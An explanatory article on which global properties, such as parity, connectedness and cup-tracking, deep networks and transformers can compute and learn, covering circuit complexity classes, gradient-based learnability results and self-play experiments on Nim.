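Minsky and Papert's bounds on order apply to a single weighted sum of tests on the raw input. They don't carry over to a Go network, because each layer builds on the results of the one before. Early layers can detect links between neighbouring stones, and later layers can combine those links into longer ones.

The limit on distance also applies to one kind of convolutional network. Suppose a network has $n$ layers of 3×3 filters, averages its final values over the board and compares the average with a threshold. Each final value depends on a window of $2n+1$ by $2n+1$ points, so the network is a diameter-limited perceptron with a large diameter. Its values don't have to be 0 or 1, because the proof with the four pictures only adds totals. If the stretched snake is too long for any window to cover both ends, the network must get at least one of the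 four pictures wrong, whatever its weights.

Global pooling, which gives every point the board's averages and maxima, doesn't remove this limit on a sufficiently large board. Suppose a connected and a disconnected figure lie far from the edges and contain the same windows in the same numbers. Pooling then produces the same values for both, so the network still can't tell the figures apart after every point receives those values. This extends Vilfan's argument to any number of pooling steps, provided the windows are as large as the network's total reach.

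A 19×19 Go board is small enough that the receptive fields of KataGo's convolutional networks cover all of it, so Minsky and Papert's theorems don't rule out such a network judging every position correctly, including those with cyclic groups. The count of pieces minus holes also suggests a way to detect a loop with little computation. If the network can pick out the stones of one group, which is a single piece by definition, then stones minus adjacent pairs plus full 2×2 blocks gives 1 if the group encloses nothing and 0 or less if it encloses something. A one-point eye lowers the count as much as a large ring does, so the network would still have to distinguish the two.

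## Which global properties can deep networks and transformers compute in principle?

A network with a fixed number of layers can compute parity for inputs of any length. For connectedness, the number of layers probably has to grow with the input, though this depends on an unproved conjecture. Slow growth is enough, because each layer can double the length of path that the network has checked. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't rule out a network that gives the right answer for every position on a board of fixed size.

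### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists usually study these questions with circuits, which are simpler than networks. A circuit consists of gates that take 0s and 1s as inputs and output a single 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. Both can take any number of inputs, and flipping an input from 0 to 1 or back doesn't count as a gate. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any route from input to output, much like the number of layers in a network.

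Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every size requires a family of circuits, one for each size $n$. The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND and OR gates can solve with a depth that stays constant as $n$ grows and a polynomial number of gates, meaning no more than some fixed power of $n$.

Parity is easy to describe, but such circuits need many gates to compute it. The natural depth-2 circuit for a 5×5 grid has one AND gate for each picture with an odd number of black squares, and an OR gate that combines them. Each AND gate has to check all 25 squares, because a gate that left one out would accept some pictures with an even count. Each gate can therefore accept only one picture, so the circuit needs 16,777,216 AND gates.

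A third layer greatly reduces the number of gates. The total is odd exactly when an odd number of rows are odd. This can happen in 16 ways, and the circuit has one AND gate for each. To confirm that a row is odd, the circuit rules out the 16 even patterns with one OR gate each. To confirm that a row is even, it rules out the 16 odd patterns in the same way. Each row therefore needs 32 OR gates, and the five rows need 160. With the 16 AND gates and a final OR gate, the circuit has 177 gates. But the number still grows too fast, and the same design would need more than $10^{32}$ gates on a 100×100 grid.

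No fixed depth avoids this growth. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, credit the early results on AC0 to Ajtai, to Furst, Saxe and Sipser, to Yao, and to Håstad, all in the 1980s. Håstad's bound says that a depth-$d$ circuit for parity needs at least about

$$2^{\,c\,n^{1/(d-1)}}$$

gates, where $c$ is a positive constant that may depend on $d$. Extra layers make the exponent smaller, but for any fixed $d$ the total eventually exceeds every power of $n$.

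The proof sets most of the squares to random colours. Suppose an AND gate reads 40 squares and 36 of them get random values. The gate can output 1 only if all 36 have the right colour, which has a chance of about one in 69 billion. Gates with many inputs therefore nearly always become constant, and the remaining gates depend on only a few squares. Håstad showed that two neighbouring layers of such small gates can usually be swapped, which lets one of them merge with the layer above and removes a layer from the circuit. After a few rounds, the output of a circuit with too few gates no longer depends on some of the remaining squares. Parity depends on all of them, so the circuit cannot compute it.

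For about four decades, nobody could prove a larger depth-3 bound of this kind for any explicitly described function. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found a function that needs substantially more gates.

### Majority gates make parity easy

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Adding constant inputs changes how many of the other inputs must be 1. For example, a gate with the 25 squares and 16 constant 1s as inputs has 41 inputs, so it outputs 1 when at least 21 of them are 1, which means at least five squares are black. With different constants, 25 such gates can reproduce the first layer of Gamba's two-layer machine, which tests whether at least one square is black, at least two, and so on.

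One more majority gate computes the parity. It flips the results of the even-numbered tests, whereas Gamba's machine subtracts them. With three black squares, tests 1 and 3 contribute two 1s, and the flipped tests 4, 6, and so on up to 24 contribute 11, for a total of 13. With four black squares, the flipped test 4 becomes 0 and the total falls to 12. Every odd count gives 13 and every even count gives 12, so a majority of the 25 inputs is 1 exactly when the count is odd.

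| Circuit for the parity of 25 squares | Depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AND and OR gates | 2 | 16,777,217 |
| AND and OR gates | 3 | 177 |
| Majority gates | 2 | 26 |

The class TC0 has the same limits on depth and size as AC0 but also allows majority gates, which let it compute parity. On larger grids, the number of majority gates needed for parity grows only in proportion to the number of squares. Chen and colleagues note that TC0 captures what neural networks of constant depth can compute. The Go networks fit this description as long as they have the same number of layers for every board size and the numbers they use don't have too many digits.

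### Parity with attention

Attention computes weighted averages, and parity is hard to determine from an average. In 2020, Michael Hahn proved two limits. The first concerns hard attention, a simplified form in which each item attends only to the highest-scoring item. Fixing a small share of a long input in the right way makes the network's output independent of most of the rest, so the network can't compute parity. The second concerns ordinary attention. Under mild assumptions, changing one of $n$ items changes the output by an amount at most proportional to $1/n$. The outputs for odd and even inputs therefore move closer together as the input grows, and the network becomes less confident.

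Low confidence doesn't have to mean wrong answers. Two years later, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer with two layers that computes parity correctly at every length. In outline, it works like this:

1. The first layer averages the whole list, which gives the share of items that are 1, and so the count $N$ as a fraction of the length.
2. Each position compares its own number with $N$ and marks itself if the two are equal. If five of seven squares are black, position 5 marks itself. A start marker at position 0 covers the case of no black squares.
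3. In the second layer, one attention head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. The head that picks up more of the mark determines the answer.

The mark is one item among $n$, so its effect on the average shrinks as $n$ grows, as Hahn's result requires. Chiang and Cholak restored the network's confidence with layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a network's values.

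The construction needs enough digits to tell apart fractions that differ by $1/n$. Theorists therefore often assume logarithmic precision, with the number of digits growing in proportion to $\log n$. Nine binary digits can number all 361 points of a Go board. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) cites a theorem of London and Kanade that the whole transformer lies in AC0 if the number of digits stays fixed and the network rounds after every arithmetic operation. Such a transformer must fail at parity once the input is long enough.

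William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision lie in TC0, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth with majority gates. Most steps in a layer combine only a few short numbers. A number with $c\log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the input length, has $n^c$ possible values, so a polynomial-size circuit can hold a table of all the answers for such a step. The other main step is adding up $n$ numbers to form an average, which circuits with majority gates can do in fixed depth. Each layer therefore needs only fixed depth, and so does a fixed number of layers.

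TC0 is only an upper limit. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* reports that Merrill and Sabharwal don't believe it is tight, so these transformers may be unable to solve some problems in TC0. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) notes that state-space models such as Mamba, which process text with a running memory instead of attention, have the same upper limit.

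### Keeping track of five cups

Five cups stand in a row, and someone shuffles them many times. The task is to work out where every cup ends up, given how each shuffle rearranges the five positions. A person can update the order after each shuffle, but a network of fixed depth can't take a separate step for each one.

The cup problem belongs to NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and depth proportional to $\log n$. TC0 lies inside NC1 because a small circuit of this kind can replace each majority gate. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the cup problem is complete for NC1, which means that every other problem in the class can be translated very simply into tracking five cups.

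Barrington's proof uses shuffles of five cups to carry out logical operations. Shuffle A moves the cup in position 1 to position 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Shuffle B moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. The sequence is A, B, A in reverse, B in reverse, where A and its reverse happen only if one condition is true, and B and its reverse only if another is.

If only the first condition is true, A happens and is then undone. If only the second is true, the same happens with B. The cups therefore move only when both conditions are true, so the sequence computes AND. When both are true, the four shuffles together move 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. This is also a single loop through all five positions, like A and B, so the sequence can be used as a building block in a longer one. Negation needs only one fixed shuffle at the end. A formula ten gates deep becomes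 at most $4^{10}$ (about a million) shuffles, and a formula of logarithmic depth becomes a polynomial number.

The trick fails with four cups or fewer, because nesting it repeatedly eventually gives sequences that leave every cup where it started. Algebraists call the groups formed by rearrangements of up to four items solvable. Parity is the case of two cups that swap places at each black square. Allender, Pochuev and colleagues (2026), in *Topology inside NC$^1$*, place problems of this kind in ACC0, a class inside TC0 whose circuits add gates that test remainders. So a network of fixed depth can in principle track four cups through any number of shuffles, but probably not five.

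### Why connectedness is harder

Testing connectedness takes little memory. The class L contains the problems that a machine can solve with about $\log n$ bits of working memory, enough to remember a few positions in the input. For figures with regular outlines, Minsky and Papert's scan tests connectedness within this limit by following edges and storing two positions.

A random walk is an easy way to check, with little memory, whether a path connects two points in a general network of links. The walk starts at one point, follows links at random, and stores only the current point and the number of steps. If a path to the target exists, the walk is very likely to find it within a polynomial number of steps. Omer Reingold showed in the 2000s how to do this without randomness. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that an OpenAI proof from October 2026 extends his result to every problem that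 a randomised machine can solve with so little memory.

Connectivity is also complete for L. A machine with $c\log_2 n$ bits of memory can be in only polynomially many situations, each consisting of the contents of its memory and its place in the input. These situations form a graph in which each one is linked to the one that follows it. Since each situation has only one successor, the start is connected to the final "yes" exactly when the machine reaches that "yes". A very simple circuit can construct this graph, so any circuit that decides connectivity also gives the machine's answer.

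A fixed-depth transformer that decided connectivity at every size would therefore put all of L inside TC0. Since TC0 lies inside NC1 and NC1 inside L, the three classes would be the same, but most theorists think they are different.

| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND and OR gates, fixed depth | Is any square black? |
| TC0 | Majority gates as well, fixed depth | Parity |
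| NC1 | Two-input gates, depth proportional to $\log n$ | Tracking five cups |
| L | Memory of about $\log n$ bits | Connectivity |

Only the first step in the table, from AC0 to TC0, is known to add any problems.

Reingold's result is about links that can join any two points, whereas stones on a board connect only to their neighbours. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) cites work by Allender and colleagues showing that, even with this restriction, connectivity in a maze is at least as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can decide connectedness on boards of every size.

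### The conjecture is still open

TC0 ≠ NC1 still appears to be unproved in December 2026, even though AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory that autumn. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, from November, calls it "the standard conjecture". No title in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the theory results that OpenAI released in October, mentions a separation of the two classes.

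The results closest to a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ concern other kinds of computation. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, a version of the P versus NP question for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the proof doesn't separate P from NP. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof that P and NP differ would not settle the question for transformers, because TC0 and NC1 both lie inside P and could still be equal.

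Known bounds on TC0 are weak. Even for circuits with only two layers of weighted votes, Chen and colleagues' advance was to raise the bound from about $n^2$ gates to about $n^{2.5}$, for a function that may take exponential time to compute. For deeper circuits, the missing piece looks deceptively small. According to *TC0 wires*, a page on a website of open problems, parity needs at least

$$n^{1+c^{-d}}$$

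wires in a depth-$d$ circuit of weighted votes, with $c$ about 2.41. Proving a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, and for every $c$ above 1 instead of only 2.41, would separate the classes.

One obstacle to separating TC0 from NC1 is that TC0 circuits can apparently compute functions that look random. Many standard proofs of circuit limits would also give a way to distinguish these functions from truly random ones, so they can't work here if the functions are as secure as cryptographers believe. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid this obstacle by using diagonalisation, which constructs a function that differs from each small circuit in turn. Nobody has yet made diagonalisation work for TC0 and NC1.

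If the two classes turned out to be equal, fixed-depth circuits could track five cups. Transformers might still be unable to, if Merrill and Sabharwal are right that transformers are weaker than TC0.

### Doubling the path at every layer

Transformers can decide graph connectivity with a modest amount of extra depth. Merrill and Sabharwal prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that it is enough for the number of layers to grow in proportion to $\log n$.

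The five-row snake illustrates the basic idea. Its 17 squares are numbered from one end to the other, and each square stores the next square's number as a pointer, except the last, which stores its own. In each layer, attention lets every square replace its pointer with the one stored at the square it points to, however far away that square is.

| Layers | Square 1 points to | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
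| 0 | Square 2 | 1 |
| 1 | Square 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Square 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Square 9 | 8 |
| 4 | Square 17 | 16 |

After one layer, square 1 points to square 3, and square 3 points to square 5. In the next layer, square 1 copies square 3's pointer, so it also points to square 5. Four layers cover the whole path, while passing a signal from square to square would take 16.

A figure with branches has no single next square, so the general method keeps a record for every pair of points. Let $R_t(i,j)$ be 1 if a path of at most $2^t$ steps joins points $i$ and $j$. Then

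$$R_{t+1}(i,j) = \bigvee_k \bigl(R_t(i,k) \wedge R_t(k,j)\bigr)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", and $\bigvee_k$ means "for at least one point $k$". A path of up to $2^{t+1}$ steps has a midpoint, and each half is a path of up to $2^t$ steps. On a Go board no shortest path has more than 360 steps, so nine rounds are always enough. The price is width, since each round checks about 47 million combinations of two ends and a midpoint. A transformer keeps only a limited amount of information at each position, so it needs somewhere to store all these records, such as blank positions added to the input.

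A network can track the cups in much the same way. It combines the first shuffle with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then combines the results in pairs until one remains. A thousand shuffles take ten rounds. The same method works for every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise while reading the input once. Merrill and Sabharwal report that the depth their theory requires for these languages closely matches the depth transformers need in practice to learn them.

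### What chain of thought adds

A language model can also take more computational steps by writing out a chain of thought. Each new word passes through all the layers and can draw on the words before it, so a longer text allows a longer computation with the same network.

For parity, the model can write "odd" or "even" after each square, and each new word depends only on the previous word and that square. For the cups, it can write the current order after every shuffle. Both tasks then require only a small, fixed amount of work per step.

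Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out how the gain depends on the length of the text. A number of steps logarithmic in the input length adds little. With a number of steps proportional to the input length, a slightly modified transformer can recognise every regular language, including the patterns that arise from five cups. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a class called P.

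Connectivity needs only $\log n$ extra layers, but $\log n$ extra words probably aren't enough, because a layer updates every position at once while a word carries only a few bits. In the snake, the first layer changes 15 of the 17 pointers, and writing them out would take at least one word per pointer. A chain of thought can instead follow the snake one square at a time, but this takes 16 steps, whereas the doubling method takes four layers. Each written step also gives the model another chance to make a mistake that carries over to the rest.

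*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* proposes using the language model to read individual events and exact computation to compose them. Similarly, KataGo's input marks rely on conventional code to count the liberties of groups in immediate danger.

The search in a Go engine is a different kind of extra computation. Each visit runs the network from scratch on another position, so it can't continue an unfinished count of a ring's liberties from the previous visit.

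### A Go board doesn't grow

These limits all concern growing inputs, so none of them shows that a fixed-depth circuit can't compute a property on a 19×19 board. The board has 361 points that can each be empty, black or white, which gives about $1.7\times10^{172}$ arrangements. A circuit of depth 2, though too large to build, could compute any property of these arrangements by using one AND gate for each arrangement that has the property and an OR gate to combine them.

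On a finite board, the theory is useful mainly for showing how much computation each method needs. The snake that fills the board takes eight doublings, but the number of layers this requires depends on details that the theory ignores. A trained transformer would need 8 layers if each doubling took one layer, 16 if it took two, and 32 if it took four. The vision transformer that Tseng's team attacked has 16 layers, so we can't tell from the theory whether it could follow this snake.

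Most rings are much shorter. In a ring of 20 stones on numbered points, the highest number takes ten steps to reach every stone if it is passed from stone to stone. If each stone instead keeps two pointers, one in each direction, four doublings are enough. By then some stones have been counted from both sides, which would change a running total of liberties but doesn't change the highest number.

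Two more steps count the liberties. The first marks every empty point next to a stone that holds this number, and the second uses attention to average the marks over the board. The whole method takes about six successive steps, so a 16-layer transformer could use two layers for each and have some left, although patches of 2×2 points would complicate the method.

A lack of depth is therefore a poor explanation for the transformer's errors on short rings, such as the one it misjudged on an 11×11 board. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* likewise says of language models that the bound for long inputs "does not establish the cause of errors on finite test inputs".

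## Does training find a global rule that the network could represent?

Training often fails to find such a rule. Networks that could compute a parity with the right weights can still do no better than chance after long training, and one transformer failed to learn whether graphs of only 14 points were connected. Training works much better when the answer depends on just a few bits, or when the examples include the intermediate steps.

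### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

Networks train by gradient descent. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the average error changes as that weight changes. The training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then computes a new gradient. This works as long as slightly better weights give slightly better answers.

Parity gives no credit for partial progress, as three random bits show.

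| Bits a rule uses | Inputs that match them | Odd inputs among these |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 4 |
| one | 4 | 2 |
| two | 2 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 0 or 1 |

A rule that uses two of the three bits is right half the time, exactly like a rule that uses none.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this means for the gradient. They picked a secret subset of $d$ bits at random and trained a network to tell whether the number of 1s in that subset was odd or even. The mathematics is simplest if each bit is 1 or −1, because the parity of a subset is then the product of its bits. Let $h$ be the target, $p$ the network's output, and $g$ the rate at which $p$ changes with one particular weight. For the squared error $\frac12(p-h)^2$, the gradient for that weight is

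$$\mathbb{E}[p\,g]-\mathbb{E}[h\,g]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. The target appears only in the second term, which measures how strongly $h$ correlates with $g$.

The $d$ bits have $2^d$ subsets, so there are $2^d$ possible targets, and no two of them correlate with each other. The squared correlations of $g$ with all the targets therefore add up to a fixed total:

$$\sum_{S}\mathbb{E}[h_S\,g]^2=\mathbb{E}[g^2]$$

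Suppose $g$ is the majority of three bits, so it equals 1 if at least two bits are 1, and −1 otherwise. Equivalently, $g = \frac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$. Its correlation is ½ or −½ with four of the eight parities and 0 with the other four, and the squares of these correlations add up to 1. With three bits, a single weight can therefore have a useful gradient for half the possible targets. With 30 bits, the squares still add up to 1, but there are 1,073,741,824 parities, so a typical correlation is at most about 1/32,768. A training program estimates averages from random examples, so it would need roughly a billion examples per step to distinguish the difference between targets from noise.

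Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for the gradient as a whole. It holds for any architecture, however deep or wide. Their experiment used a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ units, more than enough to represent every possible target. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as $d$ grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing.

The bound applies when the subset is secret. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the problem isn't hard if the subset is known in advance, and that an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory, can learn the parity of all the bits. Other architectures may still have trouble learning a fixed target. In 2025, Itamar Shoshani and Ohad Shamir proved that networks with one hidden layer fail to learn any fixed parity above a certain size if the gradients contain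 a little noise.

Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon stress in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that the bound alone doesn't prove that gradient descent fails, because the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the tiny differences between nearly identical gradients. In the earlier *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), they even say they believe gradient descent could learn a random parity in polynomial time from carefully chosen starting weights. The formal proofs of failure therefore need an extra assumption, such as an arbitrary error in each gradient. That error can be much smaller than a computer's rounding error, so the assumption is mild for ordinary training.

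### Parities that networks do learn

A sparse parity depends on only a few of the input bits. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of network learn the parity of $k$ secret bits out of $n$ in roughly $n^{O(k)}$ steps, which is close to the best that methods of this type can do. This is practical when $k$ is small but impractical when it is large. There are 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30, but about 155 million ways to choose 15.

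The accuracy in these runs stays at chance for a long time and then jumps. Barak and colleagues show that training steadily strengthens the weights on relevant bits long before the accuracy changes, because the gradient differs slightly between those weights and the weights on irrelevant bits. The jump is therefore not the result of a blind search that got lucky, and a flat accuracy curve is weak evidence that training has stalled.

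Intermediate labels help even more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network $k$ small images, each of a line that slopes up or down, and trained it to compute the parity of the number of lines sloping in one of those directions. One part of the network scored each image, and another combined the scores. When the training data contained only the final parity, the network learned slowly, and for larger $k$ it made no progress in 20,000 steps. When the data also gave the slope of each line, the same architecture did much better after 2,500 steps.

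### One cycle or two

The gradient argument relies on the correct target being an unknown member of a huge family of possible targets. Connectedness is a single fixed target, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, looked for a measure of difficulty that covers both cases.

Their "globality degree" is the smallest number of input items that give away something about the answer. More exactly, it is the smallest $k$ for which some set $S$ of $k$ positions satisfies

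$$I(X_S,\hat P_X;\,Y)\ \ge\ n^{-c}$$

for some constant $c$. Here $X_S$ is the content of those positions, $Y$ is the answer, and $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero if the two sides are independent. $\hat P_X$ is a tally of how often each item occurs in the input. The tally comes for free because a transformer can easily average over the whole input.

The test case is a list of links between $2n$ points that form either one cycle of $2n$ points or two separate cycles of $n$ points each. The network must determine whether two given points are connected. In the single cycle, these points are always exactly $n$ steps apart. Every point has one link in and one link out in both cases, so counting links doesn't distinguish them. Any $n-1$ links also look the same in both cases, because it takes $n$ links to close one of the smaller cycles. The globality degree is therefore at least $n$.

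Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million weights, using 512 new graphs at every training step. Training time rose steeply with $n$. For $n=7$, the smallest model had not reached 95% accuracy after 100,000 training steps, or about 51 million graphs. Yet the doubling method can cover a path of seven steps in three rounds.

The same kind of model seems to do well on less carefully chosen graphs. With 24 random links among 24 points, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. Further tests suggested that it relied on shortcuts, such as whether the two points had many links. A point with many links is more likely to be connected to any other, so this shortcut often works. Similarly, in Go, a rule of thumb about large groups can work well for a network until an opponent builds a ring.

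Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than a trivial guess exactly when the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They have proved part of this for a variant with three points on each of $n$ levels. Each level links to the next and the last links back to the first, so each step permutes three points. If the combined permutation returns all three points to their starting places, there are three separate cycles; otherwise there is one long cycle. Fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can track permutations of up to four points, so they can solve this task. But Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient descent will not get a transformer noticeably above the trivial score, given a polynomial amount of training and either noise or limited precision.

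The proof assumes random starting weights and random codes for the positions in the input, so that the untrained network treats all positions alike. Position codes that marked the relevant items could make some global tasks learnable, but whoever chose the codes would have to know which items are relevant.

### Which scratchpads help

A scratchpad is text that a model writes before its answer, such as a chain of thought. It gives the model more room to compute, but that doesn't help by itself. Abbe and colleagues extended their theorem to show that the barrier still applies to transformers that can write a scratchpad but get feedback only on the final answer.

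The difficulty disappears when the training examples show useful intermediate steps in a scratchpad. For parity, the scratchpad can keep a running parity. Each entry then depends only on the previous entry and one new bit, so the globality degree falls to 2. For the cycle task, the scratchpad follows the links from the first point until it either reaches the second point or returns to the first, which gives a globality degree of 3. Transformers learned both tasks easily in this form.

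The models trained with scratchpads did not necessarily learn a procedure that works for longer paths. In one experiment, every graph had 24 points, but the path in the scratchpad took six steps in training and 12 in the test. The model soon became perfect on six-step paths but failed on 12-step paths.

Abbe and colleagues fixed this with an "inductive scratchpad", in which each new step depends only on the question and the latest entry. They block attention to earlier entries and renumber the positions, so the model receives step 12 in the same form as step 2. A model trained this way generalised to the longer paths. On parity, models trained on up to 30 bits generalised to 50 or 55 bits, depending on their random starting weights. The parity result required random spaces between the bits and a scratchpad designed for the task, so the designers supplied most of the global rule.

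### Solutions that break easily

Training does produce weights that compute parity in a single pass in some transformers. Hahn and Rofin (2024) argue in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that such weights are hard to find and keep because small changes stop them from computing parity.

Their argument uses average sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that would change the answer, averaged over all inputs:

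$$as_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x \#\{\,i: f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the input $x$ with bit $i$ flipped.

| Question about 25 bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Is the first bit 1? | 1 |
| Are most of the bits 1? | about 4 |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 25 |

Changing one bit barely affects an attention average, so later steps have to magnify the difference enough to reverse the answer. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides values by their spread, which enlarges them greatly when the spread is very small. But a slight change to the weights usually increases the spread, which removes most of the magnification.

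Hahn and Rofin proved a limit on how stable such a solution can be. If a transformer answers 1 or −1 and is wide compared with its depth, a small random change to all its weights changes its outputs on long inputs by a mean square of at least about $as_n(f)/n$. For parity this is close to 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0, so even a tiny change destroys the solution if the inputs are long enough. For majority, $as_n(f)/n$ shrinks towards zero, and the theorem predicts no such problem.

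The experiments fit the theory. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each length and task. Among successful runs, the solutions for parity became steadily more fragile as the inputs grew longer, while those for the other tasks were orders of magnitude more stable. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, fragility rose sharply when the error fell to zero. With a scratchpad, the solutions stayed stable even at lengths of around 300.

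This explains why a transformer that has learned parity on short inputs usually fails on longer ones. Its weights are never exactly right, and the error from a small deviation grows with input length. The same reasoning also suggests how networks fill gaps in their training data. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of the table of a random ten-bit function, the networks completed the table with a less sensitive function than the real one.

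The theorem describes the solutions, not how training reaches them, and it strictly applies only in the limit of very long inputs. It is also in tension with the globality conjecture. The number of 1s determines the parity of the whole input, so parity's globality degree stays constant as inputs grow, and under the conjecture a transformer should efficiently learn to do better than guessing. Hahn and Rofin's result suggests that this should get harder with length. Successful runs at 25 or 30 bits don't show which is right, since both claims are about much longer inputs.

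### Nim, a game that depends on parity

Nim shows what happens when a program must discover parity through its own play. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the right move, write the heap sizes in binary and check whether each column contains an odd number of 1s. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
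|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd number of 1s? | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the nim-sum, here binary 010, or 2. The player to move can win exactly when the nim-sum is not zero, by making it zero. Only the heap of 3 has a 1 in the twos column, so the winning move is to reduce it to 1. The opponent then faces 1, 4 and 5. Any move changes only one heap, so it changes at least one column of the nim-sum from 0 to 1, and the first player can then make the nim-sum zero again. The empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps making it zero takes the last counter.

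Friedman (2022), in *Regarding Deep Learning/NIM*, suggested starting AlphaZero-style programs on small boards and adding heaps to see when they discover the perfect strategy. Zhou and Riis (2022; final version in *Machine Learning*, 2026) ran such an experiment in *Impartial Games*. Their boards had five, six or seven heaps, with starting sizes of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The policy and value networks shared an LSTM that read the board as a string with one symbol for each counter. The search used 50, 60 or 100 simulations per move, with more on larger boards.

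With five heaps, the policy network clearly beat a random policy, but its advantage shrank as the board grew. With seven heaps, its top choice was right barely more often than a random move. The value network also got worse.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network | Score for always answering "winning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | above 60% | 92.5% |
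| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

The last column follows from the rules and does not appear in the paper. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions with five heaps have a nim-sum of zero, so a network that called every position winning would be right 90% of the time. The value network's 90% is therefore poor evidence that it had learned the nim-sum. On randomly chosen positions, its 50% for seven heaps is far worse than calling every position winning would be, though Zhou and Riis compare it with a coin toss. A likely reason for the 50% is that the players alternate in every training game, so about half the positions are labelled "lost". The policy results are better evidence because Zhou and Riis measured a random policy for comparison.

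### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two kinds of mastery. A champion wins from the normal starting position against any opponent, and may do so by steering the game towards familiar positions. An expert finds the best move in every legal position.

The difference is extreme on a board with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The winning first move is to take the whole heap of 2. Every remaining heap then has a single counter, so neither player has a real choice, and a champion needs to memorise only that first move. An expert also has to handle positions where some of the single counters have gone but the heap of 2 remains. The winning move there is to take one counter from the heap of 2 if the number of single counters is odd and both if it is even, so the expert has to compute the parity of that number.

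The five-heap program was much closer to a champion than to an expert. At the start of the game, its policy gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which removes the whole heap of 9. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to removing eight counters from the heap of 9, but the only winning move removes seven. More than four million simulations didn't correct the mistake. The search visited the winning move once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in total. It would have visited the move much more often if the value network had judged the resulting position correctly, so that network must have been wrong as well.

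With seven heaps, the program did not favor a winning move even at the start of the game. Zhou and Riis list three winning first moves, and none received more than 1.2% of the search's visits after four million simulations. One of the three is a mistake, because the winning move in the heap of 9 removes three counters, not seven, but the other two are correct.

In Nim, the problem appears in the opening position, on a board of just 49 counters, whereas Wang and colleagues' adversary had to steer KataGo into rare positions to expose its weakness.

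### Wrong labels in self-play

In self-play, the program labels each position with the eventual winner of the game. Early in training the program plays badly, so a player in a winning position may make a mistake and lose, and the program then labels that position as lost.

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, gives a simple model of how such noise can build up. If each of $L$ independent events reverses the result with probability $\varepsilon$, the final result is still correct with probability

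$$\frac{1+(1-2\varepsilon)^L}{2}$$

If each of 50 events has a 1% chance of reversing the label, 68% of the labels end up correct. A random game with seven heaps lasts about 16 moves, and a 10% chance of reversal per move would leave only 51% correct. These figures are only illustrations, because real mistakes are not independent and some don't change the winner.

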